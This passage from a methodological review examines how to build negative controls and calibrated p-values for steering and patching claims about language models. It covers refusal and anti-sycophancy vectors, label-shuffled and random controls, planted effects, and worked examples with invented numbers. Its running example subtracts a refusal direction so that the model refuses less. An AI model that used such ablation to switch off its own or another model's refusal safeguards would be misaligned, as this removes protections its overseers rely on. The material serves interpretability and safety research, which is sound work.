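The result depends on the choice of neutral prompts. Arditi and colleagues kept only refusal directions whose removal changed little on harmless prompts. Controls matched to such a direction on harmless prompts would have to be weak, and the target would stand out partly because of how the researchers selected it. Matching by length avoids this problem but brings back the other one, so it makes sense to report results from both kinds of matching.

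### What SteerCheck found

Luo and colleagues used this matching in SteerCheck, their test of whether a steering effect is specific. They steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to make it less sycophantic and measured the change in a logit difference between two answers on 128 items. The target changed it by 4.23. They compared this with 320 directions from each of three families:

| | Random | Principal subspace (k = 8) | Label-shuffled |
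|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of control effects | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Controls with a larger effect than the target | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| p-value after correction for three families | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation of cosine similarity to the target | 0.014 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Controls with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

The p-values are rank p-values, calculated as (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of the B controls with an effect at least as large as the target's. For the shuffled family, this is 5/321, or about 0.016. Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the target failed against the shuffled family and passed against the other two. Under the usual threshold of 0.05, it would have passed against all three.

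The random directions moved the score the same way the target did, by 1.12 on average, or about 26% of the target's effect.

The bottom rows of the table show a problem with label shuffling. The shuffled vectors average to zero, but individual ones often point strongly toward or away from the target. All four that beat the target had a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.80, so they were close to copies of it.

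More prompts don't fix this. Let u be the target direction scaled to length 1. The part of a shuffled vector that lies along u has a typical size of rms(d_i·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The whole vector has a typical length of rms(‖d_i‖)/√n. The number of pairs cancels when one divides the first by the second, and the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is roughly

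A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

A is large when individual pairs point along the average direction, as researchers hope they will in a good set of prompts. A was 0.61 in this experiment, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of prompts, model and layer in two related series of Qwen models, simulated shuffles gave values from 0.44 to 0.92.

Luo and colleagues stress that this leakage doesn't make the p-value invalid. If the labels carry no information, flipping them makes no meaningful difference, so the target is one more draw from the same distribution as the controls. But if the target has a real effect, many of the controls contain part of it, so the test is less likely to detect it. The problem is worse for drug-style calibration, because fitting a distribution to these controls would count part of the real effect as systematic error.

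Making half the shuffled signs positive and half negative should reduce the leakage. The ε_i then sum to zero, so the average contrast cancels exactly and only the differences between pairs remain. Luo and colleagues used balanced shuffles in a later experiment, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16, but they didn't report how much alignment remained.

Even without leakage, beating random directions is weak evidence that a direction is special. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by their similarity to the target, those with a cosine similarity near 0.3 had 73% of its effect, even though they pointed mostly elsewhere, and those near 0.7 had 91%. The sign clearly mattered, though, since subtracting the target changed the score by −3.90.

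SteerCheck's second requirement is that the effect on the least responsive items must also exceed that of the controls. The target failed this requirement against all three control families, so it failed overall. To check that a vector could pass at all, SteerCheck also tested one that makes models continue English text in French. It met both requirements in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for reducing toxic language passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Neither vector still passed in any model after a conservative allowance for small violations of the exchangeability assumption.

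The anti-sycophancy vectors also transferred poorly to new questions. On 1,024 fact-checking items, they moved Qwen's logit difference in the intended direction but did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the three models tested.

Another experiment presented each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right. Across two models, each scored in two ways, steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user in all four cases and lowered the score for agreeing with the correct user in three. The vector seemed to make the model contradict people whether they were right or wrong. The prompts with a correct user serve as an outcome control, and they revealed a problem that testing any number of irrelevant directions would have missed.

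When three people rated the models' written answers, DeepSeek corrected wrong users 17 percentage points more often and showed no sign of getting worse with correct users. Qwen showed no clear improvement. An automated judge agreed too poorly with the human raters for the team to rely on it.

### Controls in 109 steering settings

SteerCheck's main comparison covers one behavior at one layer of one model. Raj tested 109 settings with fewer controls. To select them, Raj chose a layer for each model and behavior, then the strongest effect that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy in general-knowledge and reasoning tests. Some settings increased the behavior and others reduced it. Raj compared each setting with 20 random directions of the same length, 20 directions built from shuffled labels, and 20 random directions matched on KL divergence.

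On new questions, the target vectors moved the probability of the chosen answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from 0.105 to 0.144. The average for every control family was within about 0.003 of zero. But the share of settings in which the target beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls depended on the family:

| Model | Random, same length | Label-shuffled | Random, same KL divergence |
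|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95.7% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 53.1% | 84.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| All 109 settings | 96.3% | 72.5% | 84.4% |

With 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest effects, so an irrelevant direction would exceed it roughly 5% to 10% of the time. The targets exceeded it far more often. But in 30 of the 109 settings, at least one label-shuffled vector did about as well as the real one or better. Leakage could explain this. If some shuffled vectors resemble the target and others resemble its opposite, they would average out to zero even though individual ones had large effects.

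The averages near zero could also hide an effect that the controls share. If steering with any vector made a model refuse less, this would count as a gain in settings meant to reduce refusal and as a loss in settings meant to increase it, so averaging over both would cancel most of it. Researchers therefore need to estimate the mean of the controls separately for each claim.

### Controls for activation patching

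In patching experiments, the control can be an activation with the wrong content. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model answered a question into the run in which it explained its answer. This moved the measured output by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189. The first result is therefore little evidence that the explanation reuses the earlier computation.

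Patching in any activation of the right kind therefore produced almost all of the effect. In a version that kept all prompts the same length, the difference between the two sources was −0.002 (interval −0.041 to 0.022). An earlier version had deleted the cue instead of replacing it, which shifted every later token and produced a spurious effect.

For a claim about a component, the controls are other components. Eftekharizadeh matched them by layer and type, because attention and MLP outputs differ in size and some layers affect the output more than others. To test a claim about refusal, a researcher could patch an attention head's output from a harmful request into a harmless one, then do the same with other heads in that layer. To control for the content of the patch, the researcher would use outputs from runs on a different harmless request.

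### Networks with random weights

A more radical control is to run the full analysis on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. This is the equivalent of the 2009 study that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the people's emotions.

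The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. In every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes told positive from negative film reviews more accurately than guessing. But by the rank p-value, they did no better in any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even random layers pass on some information about the words in a review. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

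Random weights are much less useful as a control for steering. A network with random weights produces gibberish and never refuses, so steering can't change its refusal rate. The paper also suggests milder changes, such as randomizing a single block, using a partly trained version of the model, or randomly rotating its activations. A partly trained chat model might refuse sometimes, but its refusal direction could already be real. Randomly rotating a steering vector just produces an isotropic direction.

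### A panel for "this direction controls refusal"

Suppose a researcher builds and selects a refusal vector as Arditi and colleagues did, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracts it at one layer. On 100 new harmful prompts, the refusal metric falls by 3.6. The following panel would test whether this drop is larger than irrelevant vectors can produce. Its design draws on the experiments above, but nobody has validated it as a whole.

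Vectors for unrelated concepts are probably the most informative family of negative controls, because the refusal vector is also a difference in means between two meaningful sets of prompts. The researcher could contrast past and present tense, animals and plants, or British and American spelling, with 128 prompts on each side. Concepts related to danger, honesty, role-play or testing are too close to refusal, and the personality traits that Li and colleagues found to affect safety are too.

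The researcher has to make these choices before measuring any effects. Dropping a control vector because it changed refusal "too much" would understate how much the controls vary and make the target's p-value too small.

Some of the remaining vectors will overlap with the refusal direction by chance. The researcher can remove this overlap with the ablation formula, v − (r̂·v)r̂. But if a control and the refusal direction share a component that merely disrupts the model, the formula removes that component too and makes the control too weak. Running the panel with and without the correction shows how much the results depend on it.

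Label-shuffled controls test the method used to construct the direction. The instructions don't come in pairs, so the researcher splits all 256 into two random groups and subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. The cosine similarity between the result and the refusal direction then has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the share of the activations' variance that lies along the refusal direction. If that share is 20%, the standard deviation is 0.45, so the refusal direction leaks substantially into the controls. Putting exactly 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions in each group removes the main cause of this leakage.

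Each shuffled control should also go through the same selection as the target. The researcher computes a shuffled vector for every layer and position and keeps the one that lowers refusal most on the validation prompts. Without this step, only the target benefits from being the best of many candidates.

Random directions are easy to generate, and they measure general disruption, but the researcher shouldn't pool them with the concept vectors. Suppose both kinds of control have an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for random directions and 1.5 for concept vectors. The refusal vector's effect of −3.6 is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean of the concept vectors alone, but 3.3 from the mean of an equal mixture, whose standard deviation is 1.08. Adding controls with small effects would make the claim look stronger without providing new evidence about the refusal vector.

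For outcome controls, the researcher can subtract the refusal vector while the model answers questions that don't call for a refusal, such as which of two sentences is grammatical. These shifts aren't directly comparable in size with 3.6, so they belong in a separate check. The most useful controls would resemble Luo and colleagues' correct users. With questions whose right answer is a plain "no", the researcher could test whether subtracting the vector reduces refusal or just makes the model more agreeable.

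## How would a calibrated p-value for a patching or steering effect be computed?

The drug-safety formula needs only an effect estimate and its standard error from each control. Steering and patching experiments can supply both, so a researcher could run the R package by Schuemie and Suchard on shifts in refusal log-odds without changing its code. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits the drug-safety model to patching or steering effects.

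The closest related method comes from Syed (2026), *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs*, which used records of 3,442 operations to study how drugs and ventilator settings affect vital signs. As negative controls, Syed paired each patient's vital signs with another patient's drug and ventilator changes, which can't have affected them. The calibrated estimate is the ordinary estimate minus the average estimate from eight such swaps. Its standard error combines the variation between swaps with the variation between patients. The drug-safety formula likewise subtracts a mean and adds a variance.

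Language-model researchers have already tried several parts of this procedure separately, including rank p-values, repeated searches and planted effects. The procedure below, which is only a proposal, combines them with the drug-safety model.

### The procedure

1. Fix the claim and everything it depends on: the direction, the layer and token positions, the strength, the prompts and the outcome. For example, the claim might be that adding a certain vector at layer 14 with strength 8 makes the model refuse borderline requests more often, because the vector represents refusal.
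2. Choose an outcome scale with no floor or ceiling, such as log-odds.
3. Build the control panel from one control family. Run the controls through the same code as the target, including any fitting, rescaling and selection.
4. For the target and each control, compute the change from the unsteered model on every prompt. The average change is the effect estimate y, and resampling the prompts gives its standard error τ.
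5. Fit μ and σ to the controls' estimates, using the likelihood from the drug studies.
6. Compute z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²) for the target and convert it to a p-value.
7. Check the calibration on controls left out of the fit.

The fit holds for only one strength. When Jung and colleagues doubled the strength of their random vector, its effect on stories grew by less than a fifth. A researcher therefore can't measure the controls at one strength and rescale the results to another.

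The scale matters because a normal distribution is unbounded, while a refusal rate must lie between 0 and 1. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that patching effects can flip sign erratically when the outcome is at its ceiling. The logit difference is a suitable scale for patching. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) points out that this difference equals the log-odds between two answers when the model may choose only those two.

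Even when effects are measured in log-odds, the behavior itself can still be at ceiling. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the log-odds fall by 2.3, but the model still refuses almost every time. Requests that the model refuses about half the time are more informative.

The controls also have to differ from each other. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single dimension of the residual stream held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B. Directions drawn to match the activations' covariance then nearly all line up with that dimension, so sixty of them would be little better than one. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before drawing the directions largely fixes this. The sign of a concept vector is arbitrary (past minus present tense, or the reverse), so the researcher should choose it by a coin flip before measuring anything.

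Raj estimated the standard errors with a paired bootstrap. It draws 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, averages their changes from the unsteered model, and repeats this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates τ. The bootstrap should resample rewordings of the same prompt as a group. Exact copies of a prompt add no information, because a model with fixed weights gives the same logits every time. For this reason, Li and colleagues report no sampling error for the conditions in which they repeated a single prompt.

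The final step is the leave-one-out check from the drug studies. In a panel of 60 controls, about three should have a calibrated p-value below 0.05. If the tests were independent, seven or more would do so only 3% of the time.

This check can succeed even when the controls miss an important source of error. Syed tested the 12 calibrated methods on a fresh swap between patients, and none accepted a false relation. Syed then tested them on a different control, which kept each patient's own drug and ventilator changes but moved them to random times, and nine of the 12 accepted between 2 and 16 false relations. A steering study could similarly calibrate on concept vectors and then test the calibration on label-shuffled vectors.

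### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher adds a supposed refusal vector and measures the change in refusal log-odds on 100 borderline requests. The average change is 1.20, which multiplies the odds of refusing by 3.3, and its standard error is 0.15. The ordinary test gives z = 1.20/0.15 = 8.0.

The researcher then runs 60 vectors for unrelated concepts through the same code. The fitted distribution has μ = 0.30 and σ = 0.40, so a typical irrelevant vector also makes the model refuse somewhat more. The calibrated statistic is

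z = (1.20 − 0.30) / √(0.40² + 0.15²) = 0.90 / 0.427 = 2.11

with a p-value of about 0.035. The effect is still significant at the usual threshold, but the evidence is now modest.

More prompts would barely help:

| Prompts | Standard error | Ordinary z | Calibrated z | Calibrated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 1.80 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 8.0 | 2.11 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 0.075 | 16.0 | 2.21 | 0.027 |
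| Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 2.25 | 0.024 |

The result depends much more on the spread of the controls, σ. If σ were 0.20 instead of 0.40, the calibrated z with 100 prompts would be 3.6 and the p-value 0.0003. If σ were 0.60, z would be 1.46 and the result would not be significant. The formula also treats μ and σ as known, although we only estimate them from 60 controls.

A researcher can use the same numbers to calculate how large the specific effect must be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. It must be about 1.2 with 100 prompts and about 1.1 even with unlimited prompts. A researcher who expects a smaller effect needs a different design, such as a weaker intervention that disturbs the model less or a vector built from better-matched prompts.

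### Shared prompts and a shared baseline

The drug-safety likelihood multiplies one term per control, which assumes that the controls' random errors are independent. They aren't independent in a steering experiment, because every vector is tested on the same prompts and every effect is calculated by subtracting the same unsteered result. If the sample happens to include many requests on which the model is easily swayed, all the effects come out too large. If the outcome is a refusal rate from sampled text, and the steered and unsteered rates are equally noisy, the shared baseline alone gives the errors in any two effects a correlation of 0.5.

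A more accurate model treats all the estimates jointly. For the controls, it is

y ~ N(μ1, σ²I + T)

where y is now the list of estimates, 1 is a list of ones, I is the identity matrix, and T is the covariance matrix of the random errors. To estimate T, the researcher draws one bootstrap sample of prompts, recomputes every effect on that same sample, and repeats. The target belongs in the same matrix, because its error correlates with the controls' errors.

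Suppose every estimate has standard error τ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The shared part of the error shifts all the estimates equally, so the controls vary around their average with variance σ² + (1 − ρ)τ². A fit that ignores this correlation subtracts the full τ² and therefore underestimates σ² by ρτ².

But the formula for z then adds τ² back. The denominator becomes √(σ² + (1 − ρ)τ²), which is correct, because subtracting μ from the target's estimate also removes the error that it shares with the controls. The two mistakes cancel as long as the target uses the same prompts and has about the same standard error and correlation as the controls. (When the shared error is so large that the fitted σ² would be negative, the software sets it to zero, and the test becomes too strict.)

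The cancellation fails if the researcher measures the target on different prompts. The variance should then be σ² + (1 + ρ)τ². With σ = 0.20, τ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.8, the correct denominator is 0.28, while the independent fit gives 0.21. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 15%. Reusing a published μ and σ for a new set of prompts is therefore risky, even with the same model and layer.

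A simpler remedy is to compare the target with each control prompt by prompt. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* subtracts a random vector's change from the target's change on the same pair of prompts before averaging, which cancels the baseline. If both effects have a standard error of 0.15 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.095. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.21.

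The 60 paired contrasts aren't independent either, since they all contain the target's error. Averaging them doesn't remove that error, so the full analysis still needs T. With a target and 60 controls, T has 1,891 separate entries, which is a lot to estimate from 100 prompts. Assuming one common correlation would probably make the estimate more stable.

### Ranks or a normal distribution?

The rank p-value, (b + 1)/(B + 1), does not assume that the biases are normally distributed. In the worked example, about one of the 60 controls should have an effect of 1.20 or more under a normal distribution. The rank p-value is 2/61 (0.033) if exactly one does and 1/61 (0.016) if none does. The one-sided calibrated p-value is 0.018, so the two methods roughly agree.

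However extreme the effect, a rank p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of controls. This limit matters when researchers correct for several tests. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 controls in each of three families. After correction, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was above their threshold of 0.01. They calculated that they needed at least 299 controls per family and used 320. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tests the effect of removing directions, used 500 random directions, for a minimum of about 0.002. The p-values for its eight main tests all remained below 0.02 after correction.

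A p-value from a fitted normal distribution has no such minimum. If the target's effect in the worked example were 2.50, the calibrated p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷, but 60 controls can't show that an irrelevant vector has an effect this large only once in several million tries. If the biases instead followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, the p-value would be about 0.001, because that distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. The two distributions would be hard to distinguish with only 60 controls.

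Control effects in steering are likely to have heavy tails. Most unrelated concepts may overlap very little with refusal while a few overlap a lot, and a panel with that mixture has more extreme effects than a normal distribution would produce.

The rank method still assumes exchangeability, and it also needs the target and the controls to have similar random error. If a researcher saves compute by running each control on 25 prompts and the target on 400, random error spreads the controls out, and the rank p-value is usually too large. The normal model can handle this because it separates σ from τ. It also estimates the size of the nonspecific effect, which the rank method doesn't. Reporting both p-values requires no extra runs. A calibrated p-value far below 1/(B + 1) should count as an extrapolation.

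### When the target is the best of many candidates

The calculation so far applies to a single direction chosen in advance. In practice, the target is usually the best candidate from a search over layers, token positions or attention heads. Suppose 100 irrelevant candidates have nonspecific effects drawn from the distribution in the worked example. The largest effect would be about 1.30 on average, and there is a 71% chance that at least one would exceed 1.20. If the supposed refusal vector was the best of 100 such candidates, its calibrated p-value of 0.035 would not be evidence of a specific effect.

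Testing the winning candidate on new prompts, as Raj did, removes only the advantage it gained by chance on the first set. A candidate that won because it disturbs the model in a way that happens to raise refusal will also raise refusal on new prompts.

A selection-matched null repeats the whole search for every control. The refusal panel already includes this search for label-shuffled vectors, and it should also be run for concept vectors. Each of the 60 controls is then also the best of many candidates, and the calibration is the same as before.

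*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much a researcher's choice of score and cutoff can change a p-value. It examined four attention heads in Gemma 4 31B that had stood out when removed. All four ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text. Random shuffles of the scores placed all four that high with probability 0.0013. The researcher could also have picked another score or cutoff, so a second version of the test let every shuffle use the best of three scores and three cutoffs, which raised the p-value to 0.0133.

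*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* applies the same idea to a search through tens of thousands of features for those most active in a certain kind of text. It shuffles the texts between groups 200 times and, after each shuffle, records the largest difference in activity across all features. This gives the distribution of the largest difference that would arise by chance. The test covers how active the features are, not the effects of steering with them.

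Li and colleagues used interventions to search for attention heads that make a small model's answer depend on how often two symbols appear in the prompt. Their program ranked all 384 heads, tested 192 individually, kept 48, and assembled a set of up to 12. For the null, they randomly swapped the high-count and low-count labels within pairs of prompts and reran the entire search 99 times. No rerun matched the real score of 2.69, so the rank p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 reruns.

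That test was easier to pass than it looks, because the score can't exceed the size of the count effect that the heads are meant to explain, and random swaps nearly cancel that effect. In a separate run of the same setup, the count effect was about 3.2. Random swaps over 96 pairs would typically shrink an effect of that size to about 0.3, so the null searches had almost no chance of reaching 2.69. The result shows that the score depends on a real count effect, but it is only weak evidence that the heads are specific to that effect. A search that starts from an unrelated concept but still measures refusal would be a harder test, because the controls' effect on refusal wouldn't be forced to be small.

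Sometimes researchers want a list of features instead of the single best one, and want to limit the share of false discoveries on it. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but no connection of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if its association with the outcome is clearly stronger than its copy's. The method selected 129 of 512 features as related to a text's sentiment, while keeping the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10%. Because the method tests association, steering with a selected feature may have no effect.

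The knockoff cutoff uses large negative effects to estimate how many large positive ones are spurious. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (Zhang, 2026) shows why applying it directly to steering effects can fail. Shared noise can push many irrelevant effects in the positive direction at once, leaving few negative ones, so the estimate is too low. With normally distributed scores, no real effects and any fixed positive correlation between the scores, the chance of reporting false discoveries approaches 50% as the number of tests grows. Properly constructed knockoffs avoid this problem, but simply measuring a set of steering effects on shared prompts does not.

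### Efron's empirical null

A sweep that tests every head in a model might supply its own controls. Bradley Efron proposed the same idea in 2004 for studies that test thousands of genes at once. If most genes are unrelated to a disease, the z-scores in the middle of the distribution come mostly from unrelated genes. Efron fits a normal distribution to these scores and looks for genes whose scores lie far outside it.

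*Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (Tian, Zhao and Sun, 2025) gives an example from a study of insulin sensitivity. In theory, the z-scores of irrelevant genes should have a standard deviation of 1, but the fitted value was 1.33. Using the fitted value raises the p-value of a gene with a z-score of 2.5 from 0.01 to 0.06.

For a patching sweep, the researcher would measure each head's effect on refusal, fit a normal distribution to the middle of the results, and judge the outliers against it. This method requires no extra experiments and accounts for errors the heads share. I found no published application of it to patching sweeps.

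Efron's method works only if most heads are irrelevant to the behavior being tested. That is plausible for a narrow task, but if many heads each contribute a little to refusal, their real effects widen the bulk of the distribution and become harder to detect. The bulk may also be a narrow spike near zero, because many heads do almost nothing on a given prompt. Any head that does something important, such as tracking the format of a conversation, would then look highly significant even if it has no special role in refusal. Efron's null can show that a head is unusual among heads, but controls with irrelevant content are still needed to distinguish a role in refusal from general importance.

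Tian and colleagues also warn that the true null often has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and that small errors in its fitted mean and spread can badly distort the results. They instead split each gene's measurements into two halves and add the two averages to get a statistic that contains the effect. Subtracting one average from the other cancels the effect and leaves only noise, which serves as a control.

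This wouldn't work for the specific effect of a steering vector. If the two halves are different prompts, the difference cancels the nonspecific effect along with the specific one, leaving only random error, which the ordinary standard error already covers.

### Planted effects

Negative controls can't show whether an experiment would detect a real effect. Reblitz-Richardson had this problem when testing whether directions in OLMo-3-7B lay within a subspace related to morality. At the position that determines how the model responds, moral directions that should have passed scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was as high as 0.56. A low score for another direction at that position would therefore not have been evidence that it lay outside the subspace.

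Luo and colleagues planted effects of graded strength. They mixed the gradient of their sycophancy score (the direction that raises it fastest) with an unrelated direction:

v(t) = t ĝ + √(1 − t²) n̂

Here ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1, n̂ is a direction perpendicular to it, and t is the cosine similarity between v(t) and the gradient. They scaled the vectors so that each disturbed neutral prompts by the same amount.

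| Cosine similarity t | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 1.70 | 2.50 | 3.42 | 3.94 | 4.27 |

The detection rule required most of the planted vectors at a given level to beat the 95th percentile of all three control families, and only those with t = 0.20 passed. The real anti-sycophancy vector had a similarity of 0.154 to the gradient, so the rule would probably have missed an effect of about that strength. Compared with random directions alone, the planted vectors began to stand out at a similarity between 0.05 and 0.07.

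Planted effects can also fail, so they need their own check. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* removed gradient directions that should have damaged predictions of one kind of token more than other predictions. It used these directions as positive controls only in the two settings where fewer than 10% of them had the opposite effect.

Without positive controls, calculating a calibrated interval again requires assuming that the bias is the same at every effect size. In the worked example, the interval for the specific effect would then be 0.90 ± 0.84, or 0.06 to 1.74.

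That assumption did little harm in one large drug study. Mulgrave et al (2020), in *Bayesian Posterior Interval Calibration to Improve the Interpretability of Observational Studies*, calibrated estimates for depression treatments and measured how far the intervals' coverage was from 95%. In one database, the typical gap fell from 0.61 to 0.05 with negative and positive controls, and to 0.08 with negative controls alone. A model with constant bias usually did slightly better than one whose bias changed with the true effect.

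Steering is unlikely to be so simple. In the table from Luo and colleagues, ten times the similarity produced only 2.5 times the change in score. A straight line through the first two points would predict a change of 6.5 at t = 0.20, instead of 4.27. The effect can even reverse. *Steering grids* describes a feature in a small Qwen model that seemed to represent statements like "as an AI, I don't have feelings". The model made such statements in 87.5% of its answers without steering, and in none when the researchers strongly amplified the feature.

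A researcher could build positive controls for refusal by finding how much of the gradient direction raises the refusal log-odds by 1, 2 or 3 on separate prompts, then adding that amount to each negative control vector. The combined vector has a known planted effect and keeps the control's nonspecific effect. As with the synthetic drug cases, the held-out check should exclude a control and all versions made from it from the fit at the same time.

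Suppose, again with invented numbers, that planted effects of 0, 1, 2 and 3 produce average measured effects of 0.30, 1.10, 1.70 and 2.10. The measured effect grows more slowly as the planted effect increases, so the linear systematic-error model from the drug studies doesn't fit, but the researcher can interpolate between the points. If the spread stays the same, the target's measured effect of 1.20 corresponds to a specific effect of about 1.2, with an interval from 0.1 to 2.8.

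The upper limit is more than one unit higher than in the simple calculation, because large specific effects all produce similar measurements near the top of the curve. For a target with a measured effect of 1.50, the interval would have no upper limit within the tested range.

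## How many negative controls are needed?

The 60 negative controls in the worked example were an illustration. A researcher needs a few dozen to estimate μ and σ, but may need several hundred for a rank p-value to stay significant after correction for many tests. The controls also need to be varied, as well as numerous, to cover the kinds of bias that could affect the target.

### Estimating the mean and spread

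The calibrated p-value is calculated as if the fitted μ and σ were the true values. With a small panel, these estimates can be far off, and the test then gives more than 5% false positives.

Suppose random error is negligible, the biases follow a normal distribution, and the target has no specific effect. Its estimate y is then one more draw from the same distribution as the n controls. The researcher estimates μ with the controls' average ȳ, and σ with their sample standard deviation s:

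z = (y − ȳ) / s

The average of n draws has variance σ²/n, so the numerator has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The denominator varies too, and whenever s happens to be too small, z comes out too large. The heavier tails of the t distribution account for this. The result is

z ~ √(1 + 1/n) · t(n − 1)

where n − 1 is the number of degrees of freedom. The same formula holds with substantial random error if all the estimates have the same standard error and are equally correlated. That is roughly the case when a researcher runs every vector on the same prompts.

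The drug-safety method fits σ by maximum likelihood, which in this case means dividing the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1. The fitted σ is therefore slightly smaller, and false positives are more common:

| Controls | False positives at a nominal 5%, sample standard deviation | False positives at a nominal 5%, maximum likelihood | Threshold for z that restores 5%, sample standard deviation |
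|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8% | 18.5% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 9.4% | 11.0% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 7.8% | 2.14 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.1% | 2.03 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 5.5% | 1.99 |

To correct the p-value, the researcher divides z by √(1 + 1/n) and looks up the result in a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. After a maximum-likelihood fit, the divisor is √((n + 1)/(n − 1)). In the worked example, the correction raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.043. For isoniazid, which had 34 controls, it would raise the calibrated p-value from 0.01 to about 0.02. That figure is approximate because the drugs had very different standard errors.

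When standard errors differ, a Bayesian fit is more suitable. Mulgrave et al. give μ and σ broad priors and average over their plausible values instead of using a single estimate of each. With only a few controls, the result depends noticeably on the prior for σ.

Simulations with small panels can give lower false positive rates than the table. With ten controls, Veronesi and colleagues kept false positives below 7% even in the setting with the most bias. But their target had the same moderate bias in every repetition, while the table averages over targets from the whole distribution, including its tails.

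Stricter thresholds need larger panels, because small errors in σ matter more in the tails. Suppose a researcher tests 32 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each layer is then 0.05/32, or 0.16%. If the researcher uses the sample standard deviation without the t correction, the actual false positive rate for each layer would be about 0.6% with 20 controls, 0.3% with 50 and 0.2% with 100.

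The t correction makes the false positive rate correct only on average over many possible panels, and researchers can't tell whether their own panel's estimate of σ is too high or too low. With 20 controls, the estimate is typically off by about 16%. If it is 16% too low, the uncorrected test has a false positive rate of about 10%, and if it is 16% too high, the rate is about 2%. With 100 controls, the typical error in σ is 7%, and the corresponding rates are about 7% and 4%.

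### How precise should each control be?

In the OHDSI forum thread *Counts needed for negative controls?*, the user awrosen asked how much data each control should have. Schuemie replied that nobody can tell beforehand, but as a rule of thumb, the controls should have at least as much statistical power as the hypothesis of interest.

The reason is that random error hides the variation that the controls are there to measure. If all controls have standard error τ, the typical relative error in the estimate of σ is roughly

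(1 + τ²/σ²) / √(2(n − 1))

When τ equals σ, a researcher needs about four times as many controls as they would with perfectly precise estimates.

When controls are measured very imprecisely, the fit can miss the variation in bias entirely. Suppose the true σ is 0.10, and a researcher tests 30 controls on so few prompts that τ is 0.30. If the errors are independent, the fit will estimate σ as exactly zero about 40% of the time. The p-value for a target measured on many more prompts would then not account for variation in the bias.

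OHDSI notes that researchers can reduce the uncertainty in the fitted distribution by adding controls or by making the existing ones more precise. In the sertraline example, 45 controls gave a credible interval for σ of roughly 0.21 to 0.41. The drug estimates were so imprecise that 20 perfectly precise controls would have given an interval about as wide.

In steering, using more control vectors usually helps more than using more prompts. With the worked example's σ of 0.40 and τ of 0.15, an estimate of σ from 60 controls has a typical error of 10.5%. Quadrupling the number of controls reduces the error to 5.2%, while quadrupling the number of prompts takes about as many model runs and reduces it only to 9.5%.

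### Reaching a small rank p-value

With B controls, the lowest possible one-sided rank p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 controls and 0.0099 for 100. If the researcher doubles the p-value to allow for effects in either direction, the minimum with 20 controls is 0.095, so no result could be significant at 0.05.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* illustrates this limit. Lu (2026) asked whether a direction fitted to correct and incorrect answers represents an answer's correctness or the model's belief that it is correct. Lu fitted separate directions for correctness and self-judgment on math questions, tested them on questions about movies, and then did the reverse. The score measured how much better the self-judgment direction transferred than the correctness direction. The study only read information from the activations and did not steer the model.

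Lu compared each score with 100 repetitions using shuffled labels and 100 using random directions. Four models, two transfers and two kinds of control gave 16 comparisons. All 16 had a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 repetitions (1/101), even though the scores ranged from 0.138 to 0.761. Judging by the reported ranges of the random-direction results, the smallest score was about 4 standard deviations from their mean and the largest about 21.

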